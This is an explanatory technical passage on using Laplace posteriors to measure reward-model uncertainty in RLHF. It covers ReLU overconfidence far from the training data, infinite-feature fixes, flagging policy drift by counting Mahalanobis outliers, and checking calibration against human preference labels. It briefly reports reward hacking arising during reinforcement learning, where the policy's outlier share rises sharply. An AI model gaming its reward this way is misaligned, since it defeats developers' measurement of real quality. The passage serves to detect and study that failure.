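The variance of a margin grows with the square of the distance between two responses' features, so a Laplace posterior can flag some kinds of drift. The theory behind this comes from image classifiers and similar networks. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) studied networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far from the training data, such a network's output changes linearly along any straight line, so the margin can grow without limit and the point estimate's confidence can approach 100%. The paper shows that a normal distribution over the weights, even just those of the last layer, fixes this overconfidence.

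In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers note that networks with this fix can still be overconfident far from the data. The standard deviation s and the margin m both grow in proportion to the distance, so the mean win probability levels off at the limit given earlier, σ(1.6m/s). That limit is 0.69 if m/s is 0.5 and 0.9997 if m/s is 5. In the length example, m/s is 57, so the limit is almost exactly 1.

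"An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence" adds infinitely many features to the network, so that the variance grows as the cube of the distance from the training data. The standard deviation eventually outgrows the reward margin between two responses, and the predicted win probability returns to 50%. The extension works on networks that are already trained and leaves predictions near the data unchanged.

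Neither result applies directly to a language model's reward head. The features have a roughly fixed length, so a response can't move arbitrarily far away, and drift appears mainly as a change in the direction of h. The posterior gives higher uncertainty after that change if it involves directions in which the preference pairs rarely differed. Yang and colleagues' best-of-n results are consistent with this, since their penalties grew as selection became stronger.

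A developer can track this kind of drift during training by counting outliers among the policy's responses, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does. If the 128 features of the starting policy's responses were normally distributed, the responses' squared Mahalanobis distance would average 128 and exceed 168 only 1% of the time. The method flags responses beyond such a threshold. In the paper's runs, the flagged share stayed low early in reinforcement learning, then rose sharply as reward hacking appeared.

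The same approach would work with a Laplace posterior, by counting the margins whose standard deviation exceeds the starting policy's 99th percentile. A rising count would be a reason to stop or to collect more labels, but a steady count would be weak reassurance because uncertainty from other features can mask an increase. If those features already give each margin a standard deviation of 1.2, the growth from 0.01 to 0.11 in the length example raises the total only to 1.205.

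Testing calibration where the policy goes requires labels for the policy's own responses. At several checkpoints, a developer could pair current responses with reference answers, record the posterior-mean probability that each response wins, and ask people which of the two they prefer. If the predictions average 90% and the responses win 60% of the time, the posterior is overconfident at that checkpoint. A hundred labels would measure a win rate near 60% with a standard error of about 5 points. Proxy and gold rewards are on different scales, which makes it hard to say whether an interval for one contains the other, and comparing win rates avoids this problem. The same labels could then update the posterior, but the policy would move again, so the developer would have to repeat the test.
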